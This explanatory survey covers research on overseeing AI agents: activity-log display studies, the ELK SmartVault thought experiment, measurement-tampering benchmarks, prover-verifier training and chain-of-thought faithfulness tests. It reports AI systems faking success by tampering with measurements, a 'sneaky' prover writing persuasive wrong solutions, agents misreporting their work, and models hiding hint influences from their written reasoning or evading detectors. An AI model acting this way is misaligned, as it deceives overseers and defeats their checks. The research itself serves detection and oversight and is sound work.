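An employer can measure whether reviewers check an agent's requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they refuse, and occasionally inserting a wrong request that software blocks before it can take effect. If reviewers approve these wrong requests, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. Anthropic's experiment tested each person this way once. A workplace version should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a reviewer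 who refuses everything would otherwise pass the test.

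## Activity logs: checking an agent's work afterwards

People often give a task to an agent to avoid watching it or approving every step, so they can only check its work afterwards. They do this using the *trace*, a record of the agent's plan, steps, tool calls and screenshots. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and listed visible step-by-step traces among six design patterns that regulators could require. They warn that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the user. Both problems have occurred in experiments with agents that operate a web browser.

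### How an agent reads and uses a web page

A browser agent can receive a web page as a screenshot, in which case the model has to find the buttons and text boxes in the picture. It can also receive the page's structure, which is the code that tells the browser what links, buttons and boxes to display. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, print a fragment of what one agent received:

```
[0]<a title="" />, [1]<div />, [2]<textarea ...>
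```

Element 0 is a link, element 1 is a section of the page, and element 2 is a text box. The model can use these numbers in its commands, for example `click(index=24)`, which makes it easy to hit the right target. However, the link in this fragment has an empty title, so its line doesn't show where it leads. A screenshot may show what the link is for, but the model then has to specify the position of the click, and a small error can press the wrong button.

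Many agents combine the two methods, but neither guarantees that the model has an up-to-date view of the page. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that relevant information may be hidden, delayed or out of date when the agent acts. For instance, a banner may load after the screenshot and push a "Cancel" button to where "Confirm" used to be.

### What Magentic-UI displays

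*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental agent of the same name from Microsoft Research. A coordinating model writes a plan and assigns the steps to helper agents. One of these, WebSurfer, clicks, types and scrolls in a browser, then returns a list of its actions and a screenshot of the page. Other helpers write code or work with files.

The screen shows:

- the user's task and the plan, in ordinary sentences
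- each action, such as typing an address into the browser's address bar
- a short summary of each group of actions
- the live browser, which the user can take over at any time
- earlier screenshots, which the user can open from icons beside the actions
- the final answer, with any files the agent has produced

When the agent finishes a step of the plan, the software collapses that step's actions under a heading to save screen space. A user who wants to check the details has to expand the heading.

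The text is the system's account of its work, while the browser view shows the pages themselves. The user has to notice any disagreement between the two.

### Three items in the log, two in the cart

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at the same time. All were familiar with AI agents, but none had used Magentic-UI.

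| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These results are for the person and the agent together, after any corrections the person made. They exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

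In the one wrong food order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Magentic-UI shows the browser, so the participant could probably have checked the cart easily, but nothing on the screen compared it with the log.

In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizers, although the section's heading was visible. In the aquarium task, the most common fault, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them ended up with the right answer, so missed errors don't fully explain the high failure rate.

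Some participants knowingly accepted a flawed result. One received five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". Others disagreed about the right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price.

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the table doesn't show how often agents fail in everyday use. The samples are also small, so ten failures in 12 attempts are compatible with a long-run failure rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

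### Flowchart, citation and specification

Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for the second study:

- The *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* display justifies the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
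- The *specification* has a checklist of requirements that the answer must meet and a list of assumptions the agent made, for example that a family buying museum passes won't bring guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers to completed tasks were correct. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The full log was always available. The counts below are converted from the published percentages.

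| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The specification did best, but it may have had easier tasks, since the tasks differed between displays. People also spent over two minutes longer with it than with the flowchart, and consulted the full log eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra checking rather than from the checklist.

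One participant preferred the specification because it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find. On average, participants liked the original log least but ranked it first for helping them check an answer.

### Faster checks, but no more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant lines and screenshots. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it.

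Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's accuracy and average confidence scores.

| | Original log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
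| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the new display, people caught errors faster (−0.65), were about as accurate (0.18), and were more confident when they missed an error (0.85).

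People were slightly more accurate with the new display only because they rejected fewer right answers. They did not catch more wrong answers, and they were more confident when they missed one.

All of these effects are uncertain, though, because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people moderately worse or much better at judging answers. The interval for time saved in catching an error also includes zero. The interval for overconfidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each display. The researchers made several such comparisons, so one interval could narrowly exclude zero by chance.

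Studies of this size are useful for finding out how people go wrong, because a few clear cases are enough to show that a problem exists. They can't establish which display is better. Reliably detecting an accuracy effect of 0.18 would probably take a few hundred participants, who should include people outside the technology industry.

The researchers suggest that the visible check marks may have made people too confident. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. The marks therefore only repeated the agent's account and gave people no new evidence that the work was correct.

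### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, six of the 12 participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The mistake is understandable, since people often judge a colleague's work by asking how they did it.

A good plan can still produce a wrong answer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent opens a rental site, applies the student filter and sorts the results by price. This plan is right, but the agent gets a single value wrong, searching in Highland Park instead of Detroit.

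Reasonable-looking steps are weak evidence that an agent's answer is correct if its wrong answers usually follow reasonable-looking steps too. In an invented example, an agent answers 60% of questions correctly, and its steps look reasonable in 95% of the correct runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing reasonable steps should raise a user's confidence in the answer only from 60% to about 63%.

The full log would show the wrong city, but the user would have to find it. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 runs of browser agents and marked the steps someone would need in order to check the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three were relevant. The rest included loading home pages, scrolling, and searches that found nothing useful. A user doesn't know in advance which steps matter, so checking properly means reading all 12, and longer tasks have far more.

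A summary saves this work by leaving out details. "Searched for student apartments and sorted them by price" is true of the Highland Park search, but it omits the detail that would reveal the error. Summaries tend to keep the purpose of each step and drop the values, and execution errors are often in the values. Some errors don't appear in the full log either. For example, if the agent never scrolled down to a recipe, the log has no entry for it.

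People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, participants often verified the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal an invented youth price if the calculation is correct. Programmers seem to have a similar habit. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often decided whether to look further based on whether the result visibly worked, so a fault with no visible effect would give them no reason to start checking.

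*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. It also cites a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them. That fits the third study, where a better display saved time but didn't help people catch more errors.

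### Showing the result beside the account

One remedy is to show the user what the agent's work actually produced. Zhu and Cai argue that verification should compare the observed state of the world with the user's objective, rather than ask the same model whether it succeeded. For the food order, a display could read:

| Requested | Agent's account | Cart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 items | 3 items added | 2 items |

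A person can see from the mismatch that something is wrong without reading a log, and software could flag it automatically. For other tasks, the last column could contain the lines that changed in a file, or the shop's receipt, as long as the software takes them from the file or the shop and not from the agent.

Zhang and colleagues built a version of this for web searches. A language model selects the pages the agent relied on for its answer. The software opens the live pages, repeats the agent's clicks and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. In the Detroit example, the user would see "Highland Park" in the search box and could correct it there without starting again.

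Fourteen people tested the system, each checking eight answers, half of them wrong. For four answers they had the new system's live pages, and for the other four they had the agent's reply with links to its sources. They could see the step-by-step log in both cases. Participants gave the right final answer in 46 of 56 trials with the live pages and 42 of 56 without them. When they were right, they took an average of 130 seconds with the live pages and 168 seconds without. The time saving is fairly convincing, but the difference of four correct answers could easily be due to chance.

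This method has weaknesses. The selecting model found 86% of the relevant pages, and a user may not notice that one is missing. Of its 532 highlights, 446 were valid, and some of the others contained the model's own reasoning instead of text from the page. A live page may also have changed since the agent's visit. Software can safely repeat a search, but repeating a purchase would order the goods twice, so a receipt is better for purchases.

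A display of the result also reveals only some errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 44 failed runs in which the system's own checking step had approved an error. Depending on the run, the checker should have checked the source of a claimed fact, the state of the environment, or whether the agent was doing the task the user had asked for. The cart helps an overseer check the state of the environment, but it can't show that a price came from an unreliable website or that the agent also signed the user up for a newsletter.

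The log may still be useful for automated checks. In 72% of the failed runs in that study, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Software could search for such contradictions and show them to the user. But they are easier to find once the error is known, so an automatic search would probably catch fewer and would also raise false alarms.

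Omissions are harder to catch. A user who opens the finished recipe file sees five tuna appetizers and no sign that a sixth is missing. To reveal the omission, the display would have to show the recipe site's list, including the part the agent never reached.

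## The SmartVault thought experiment: reports that no one can check

A shop's cart or a site's list of recipes is useful to an overseer because it doesn't come from the agent. Sometimes no such independent source exists, or the agent's actions can alter it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment about a diamond to ask how to train an AI system to disclose what it has worked out about the world when people can't check its answers.

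### A diamond and a camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. Its sensors and actuators are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. People see only the picture from a camera pointed at the diamond.

The system's predictor model takes the latest camera images and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. Another model, trained on people's ratings, estimates how good the predicted video would look to a person. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one with the highest estimated rating.

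People can understand some plans, such as closing a door when a thief approaches. Others are so long and intricate that people can judge them only by the predicted video. One such plan might keep the diamond safe, while another might put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera as a thief carries off the real one. If both produce the same video, they get the same rating, and the search does not favor the plan that protects the diamond.

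Extra cameras would make the trick harder, but a plan could affect all of them. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them. Someone could walk into a real vault and look, though a good fake might fool them. The thought experiment represents situations where the system can influence every inspection or where nobody has the expertise to inspect its work.

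### A component that answers questions

The predictor's activations may contain information that the picture leaves out. If a plan makes the camera replay an old recording during a theft, the predictor must represent the replay in some form, or it would predict a video of the theft. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of information *latent knowledge*, and the problem of getting a model to state it *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

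*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers adding a component called the *reporter* as an interface for human overseers. It receives the predictor's internal values and answers questions in words, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

A reporter can't disclose more than the predictor has computed. In the greenhouse with the drifting sensor, the model had only the 31 °C figure, so even a perfect reporter would have repeated it. Similarly, a predictor that detects the replay may never compute where the diamond went, but the reporter could still disclose the replay, and that would be enough to reject the plan.

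The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people fully understand. A weak AI system could operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and people can label each case correctly. Developers would then hope that the reporter also gives true answers about plans that people can't follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter: a *direct translator*, whose answers follow from the predictor's model of the world, and a *human simulator*, whose answers match what a person would believe after seeing the same video and plan.

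To compare the direct translator with the human simulator, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and people reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. A person's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor's network might have a variable for the material at every point in space. The direct translator checks the points inside the vault and answers yes if it finds diamond at any of them. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the plan and the predicted video.

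The table gives both reporters' answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" in four cases.

| What happens | Camera picture | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Thief hangs a crooked photograph before the camera | Diamond, with the photograph's edge visible | No | No | No |
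| Camera replays a perfect recording during the theft | Diamond | None they can trust | No | Yes |

The first three cases can serve as training data, and both reporters get all three right. Training reduces a model's errors on labelled cases, so these cases can't determine which reporter it produces. The two reporters answer differently in the fourth case, but people can't label it correctly.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because they lead ordinary training to favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and are fooled in ten of them. The direct translator disagrees with those ten labels and scores 990, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 1,000.

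Only the direct translator is faithful in the fourth case. But the answers are equally easy to read, and an overseer who sees a "Yes" can't tell which kind of reporter produced it. The same doubt applies to current tools that describe a model's activations in sentences.

### Three fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation where it would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, because the researchers want a method that works however capable the AI becomes. A counterexample therefore shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but it does not show how often the method would fail in practice.

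To produce better-informed labels, one person could operate the vault, try to deceive the others, and then label the case truthfully. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one that an observer hasn't thought of, the observer will be fooled. A reporter that simulates this observer will then get the case wrong, which gives the direct translator an advantage.

The breaker replies with a better human simulator, which imitates a tireless person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This simulator gets every such case right, but it fails if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person understands. Developers could use AI assistants to teach people more, but a model may learn to predict something far more easily than anyone can learn to explain it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that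 can also explain why they fold that way.

Developers could penalize complexity during training, which would favor the simpler of two equally accurate reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only the rules that connect people's concepts to the predictor's variables, which may be much shorter.

The complexity penalty works only while translation is simpler than modelling human reasoning. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a model of human reasoning has a complexity of 100 and translation from a small predictor has a complexity of 20. The penalty then favours the direct translator. A larger predictor might describe the room in terms of atoms or fields, which could raise the complexity of translation to 500 while the human simulator stays at 100. The penalty would then favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.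 Penalising computing time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

**A penalty for sudden changes.** This proposal came from a competition that the Alignment Research Center, the report's publisher, held the following January and February. The center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and $274,000 in awards. In the example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on over successive attempts. If the camera takes 30 pictures per second, the pictures are about 33 milliseconds apart. The fifth attempt takes 62.5 milliseconds, so at least one picture shows the moving screen, but the sixth takes about 31 milliseconds and can fit between two pictures.

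Almost the same thing happens in the vault in both attempts, and the direct translator gives the same answer. The human simulator's answer switches from "No" to "Yes", because a person would no longer see the screen. Developers could look for pairs of cases in which the predictor's internal values are very similar, and penalise a reporter whose answers differ sharply between the two cases.

However, similar internal values don't always represent similar situations. If the predictor stores facts in a form like sentences, inserting the equivalent of "not" barely changes its values but reverses their meaning. The direct translator should then change its answer, but the penalty would count against it for doing so.

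None of the proposals survived every counterexample. In December 2021, Christiano nevertheless gave rough personal estimates of perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### How hard the translation is

Translating between human and machine concepts is arguably the central problem of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. As computing power and data become cheaper, software can model the world in increasing detail, and prediction is no longer the main obstacle. People still have to specify what they want, and they think in terms of trees, diamonds and safety. A model built from atoms or pixels may have no single variable for any of these. A system that gives advice needs this translation as much as one that acts on its own.

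People could ask the AI to translate, but they would have to translate that request too. Someone who wants help with a foreign language might ask "What should I say to convey this?" or "What would you say to convey this?" The answers will usually match, so a system that confuses the two questions could pass many tests before the difference matters.

Translation poses a similar training problem. Suppose a model learns from large amounts of English and Klingon text, with no translations between them, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in each and can probably relate them. But if it offers "great success" and "minor success" as translations of the same Klingon word, nobody can tell which answer to reward. Other Klingon sentences contain evidence of the word's meaning, but people would need translations of the other words in those sentences to read them.

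Translation software gives some reason to hope that a predictor's internal values can be translated into English. Programs have learned to translate between human languages without paired sentences by relying on similarities in how people everywhere use words. But researchers could confirm that this worked only because bilingual speakers exist, and a predictor's internal values may resemble English much less than French does.

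Some people hope that a capable model will form roughly the same concepts as humans. Different people divide the world into similar objects, so these divisions may be useful to any system that makes predictions. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is possible for language models, but worry about "messy" mismatches, in which a model's internal variables don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

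If the model's concepts were similar to human ones, the direct translator would be simpler, and training with a complexity penalty would be more likely to produce it. That still wouldn't be guaranteed, because a model that has learned a lot about people will also have a concept of what people believe, and "the diamond looks safe to them" might be as easy to extract as "the diamond is safe".

A more practical reply is that translation matters less if the AI's actions are slow and reversible, because people could stop a plan that starts to go wrong, correct the misunderstanding and try again. In one exchange, in which neither side had measurements, a defender of this idea guessed that it would eliminate about 95% of the problems and that people could use the resulting system to help build a better one. The critic answered that most of the risk and economic value lie in the remaining 5%, and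 that waiting for a person to check each step is expensive.

Reversibility helps with errors that people notice, but in the SmartVault the picture looks perfect, so nobody has a reason to undo anything. Slowness would help only if it gave someone time to collect evidence from outside the system. The definition of "reversible" also needs to exclude plans that return a perfect copy of the diamond, because a copy doesn't reverse the loss of the original.

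### The vault as a computer program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into something researchers can test. *Measurement tampering* occurs when an AI system makes several measurements indicate success without achieving it. The paper describes its results as the first experiments to exploit the structure identified in the theoretical work on ELK.

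In this version, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an item in the list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements then test whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In a fake success, the protector might change the functions that measure shine and print the contents, and the robber might then replace the diamond with a hard rock. All three measurements would be positive even though the diamond is gone.

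The researchers wrote 29 "easy" templates for actions, which never cause a fake success, and 76 "hard" ones, which can. The training data contain 5,000 *trusted* cases, which use only easy actions and always have correct measurements. They also contain 20,000 *untrusted* cases, of which 10% are fake successes and 40% are real successes. The detection methods are given the measurements for the untrusted cases but not the true answers.

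The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements from the program's text. They then train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. If two measurements are positive and the third is negative, someone has probably tried to tamper with them and failed. In the most successful method, the probe learns to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, and the researchers then apply it to cases in which all the measurements are positive.

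Each method's score is how often it ranks a real success above a fake one when one of each is picked at random. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The two best methods scored 0.93 and 0.91 on the diamond programs. With a cut-off meant to let 5% of the fakes through, they let through 3.8% and 3.5%, but also rejected some real successes.

Roger and colleagues also built three other datasets.

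| Dataset | Example of a fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | The robber leaves a rock as hard as the diamond | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI forges a bank website to fool the auditor | Probes beat the simple methods |
| Rules for editing a text | A different rule produces the expected change | Two probes beat the simple methods |
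| Programs with test cases | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests only add equal numbers | No method beat the simple ones |

One of the simple methods, and the obvious way to train a reporter, is to train on the trusted cases and hope that the result extends to the others. On the stories, probes trained this way tended to rank fake successes above real ones. So this method can fail even in a small experiment, though we can't tell from one dataset how often it would fail elsewhere.

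It is less clear how close the better methods came to the best achievable result. According to the discussion section, they nearly matched probes trained on the true answers for the diamond programs and the stories, but according to the results section, no method came close on either.

### Later tests

According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI's page for a research project on the same problem, the usual way to find out what a model has represented is to ask it in some form. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that a capable language model could answer the question in some of their datasets, but they don't consider this a fair test because people can answer it too. The human writing used to train a model contains many true answers to questions that people understand, but none that required more than human understanding.

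*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) shows that a model's answers can omit something its internal calculations reflect. The researchers changed part of a model's reply while the model was still producing it. All 19 models assigned lower probability to the text after the change, but almost none reported any interference. When a model mentioned the oddity, it gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo or a joke. The drop in probability shows that the change affected the model, but not that the model represented it as tampering, so there may have been no hidden true answer to elicit.

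*Poser* (2024) tested whether a model's internals can be used to detect that it is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Several methods showed promise on models built for the test, but it was unclear why they worked or whether they would catch a more sophisticated pretence.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the choice between the two reporters by training a language model under evaluators of different accuracy and telling it how accurate each one is. Developers then ask the trained model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. No training case comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It could extrapolate to the truth or to the beliefs of an unusually well-informed person, and both would fit the training data.

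### From known answers to unknown ones

All these experiments depend on someone knowing the answer, if only to score the results. They are good at exposing bad methods. A detector that misses simple tampering in a ten-line program should not be trusted to monitor a power station. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work where no one knows the answer, because it carries over only if those cases resemble the known ones in the way the method requires.

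Roger and colleagues reduced this problem by withholding the true answers during training, but used them to decide which methods to present in the main part of the paper. An overseer without true answers couldn't choose methods this way. The best method for the diamond programs also depended on the ratio of fake to real successes, which an overseer wouldn't know, so Roger and colleagues suggest combining several methods.

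Another limit is that people wrote all 105 templates, so a sufficiently patient person could detect every trick in the diamond programs. The experiment can therefore distinguish a direct translator from a reporter that simulates a careless observer, but not from one that simulates a tireless expert. The direct translator and the expert simulator would differ only on a trick that no person understands, and nobody knows how to write a test case for that.

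Overseers could narrow the gap by checking some outcomes later. An outcome that people can't judge today may become obvious in a month, for example when the thief sells the diamond. Those cases would provide true labels for plans that people couldn't follow at the time. But they would be a biased sample, because the most successful deceptions are the least likely to be discovered.

The datasets also contain no AI that is trying to avoid detection. A system that developers train against a detector may stop tampering, or it may learn forms of tampering that the detector misses. Roger and colleagues recommend testing this by rewarding a model for good measurements and training it to avoid whatever the detector flags. To tell whether the model had stopped tampering or learned to evade the detector, researchers would need a separate measurement that the model can't influence.

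## Written reasoning: reading how a model reached its answer

The reporter in the SmartVault is an extra component that someone would have to train. Many language models already write out something that looks like their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and the model can use it to work out the answer.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, gives a short example. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model produces:

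```
1071 = 2*462 + 147
462 = 3*147 + 21
147 = 7*21 + 0
```

Each line uses the remainder from the line before. Once the model has written 147, that number becomes part of its input, so the model doesn't have to do the whole calculation at once. The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer.

A model's written reasoning mainly helps the model reach its answer, though it looks like an explanation. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare this text to activations in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, because training changes both only indirectly, through their contribution to the answer. This helps overseers because developers train final answers to look helpful and harmless, and reasoning that isn't trained this way may contain things the answer would leave out. But rewarding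 only the final answer also gives the model no reward for writing reasoning that informs a reader.

### The summary that users see

Users of many products never see this text. Anthropic's interface for developers returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default on many models, nothing readable. OpenAI doesn't offer the raw text from the models it hosts either, according to *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, its guide for models that people can download and run themselves. OpenAI began withholding the text with o1, its reasoning model of September 2024, partly for competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes this to mean preventing rivals from training their models on the text.

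A summary is a second translation, with the same weakness as the summaries in activity logs. In the aquarium task, an agent might write "I can't find the youth price, so I'll assume $20", and the summary might read "Worked out the cost of the tickets". The user couldn't tell that the agent had guessed. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but users can't check this because no setting returns the raw text.

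### Training a solver against a weaker checker

The raw text can be hard to read too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging ones produced after less training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

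The researchers then tried to train a solver whose work is easy to check. In place of a human reader, they used a model with about a thousandth of the solver's training compute. They call the solver the *prover* and the checker the *verifier*. Ideally, the prover would always produce correct solutions that the verifier accepts (*completeness*), and the verifier would reject every wrong solution, even one designed to fool it (*soundness*). In practice, they settled for doing well on both.

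Training alternates between the two models. The verifier learns to score solutions, using problems with known answers. The prover then earns a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, which must be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. These wrong solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same kind of error is less likely to score highly again.

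The reward depends on how a solution scores relative to others for the same problem. If it scores 2 points above average, a helpful prover gets +2 when the solution is right and −2 when it is wrong, and a sneaky prover gets the reverse. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, right or wrong, so a prover can earn a positive reward only if its solution is more convincing than average.

The sneaky solutions became subtler over time. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution incorrectly calculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three and gets 75 for the father's age. All of its multiplications are correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept it.

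In the main test, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. The researchers excluded four whose answers were no better than guessing, and collected 15,983 judgments. From round to round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as they had with the model's solutions before training, although the model now solved many more problems.

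The trained prover achieved only about half of the accuracy improvement that came from rewarding correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that it solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% when only correctness was rewarded.

Text written for a small model also became easier for people, which is encouraging because nobody trained the prover on human judgments. But the method requires known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one set of fairly easy problems. Training went well when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute, became unstable at 1/10,000, and didn't make the verifier more robust when the two were equal. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. This result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a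 month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the accuracy loss was avoidable because it came from making the prover solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs. One model solves the problem in any way it can, and a "translator" rewrites the solution for a checker. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while their version of the original method got 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

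Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, and theirs did 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than accurately describing how the solver worked. A clear proof that the father is 45 is useful even if the solver guessed, because a reader can check the proof. But the proof doesn't help an overseer who needs to know whether the model calculated the answer or found it in a leaked answer key.

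### Counting admitted hints

Nobody can read a model's full reasoning directly, so researchers test faithfulness by planting an influence on the model's answer and checking whether its written reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results and repeats the experiment with 12 open-weight models.

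In Young's version, the model answers each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If its answer changes to the hinted one, the researcher counts the hint as an influence and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is:

acknowledged influences ÷ all influences

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 200, and mentions the hint in 50 of those. Its rate of mentioning the hint is 50 ÷ 200 = 25%. The rate excludes the other 300 questions because the hint had no visible effect on those answers.

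In the Anthropic study, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. In most of these cases, the written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

Young's rates are higher, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model, and 69.7% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed in the meantime.

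The definition matters a great deal. Young scored the same answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three models judged only the cases where the software found none.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Claude's judgment | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
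| "A Stanford professor believes this answer" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's hidden data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows the problem best. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A model may write "the professor says B, but let me work it out", then produce an argument that ends at B. It is debatable whether that counts as an admission, but an overseer would at least know that the model had seen the opinion.

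Some changed answers may also be coincidences. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and 186 of 5,976 answers (about 3%) changed to the target. If coincidental changes were as common with the earlier-conversation hint, they could account for 186 of its 650 cases. Without them, its rate would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. For the other hints, the correction would be small.

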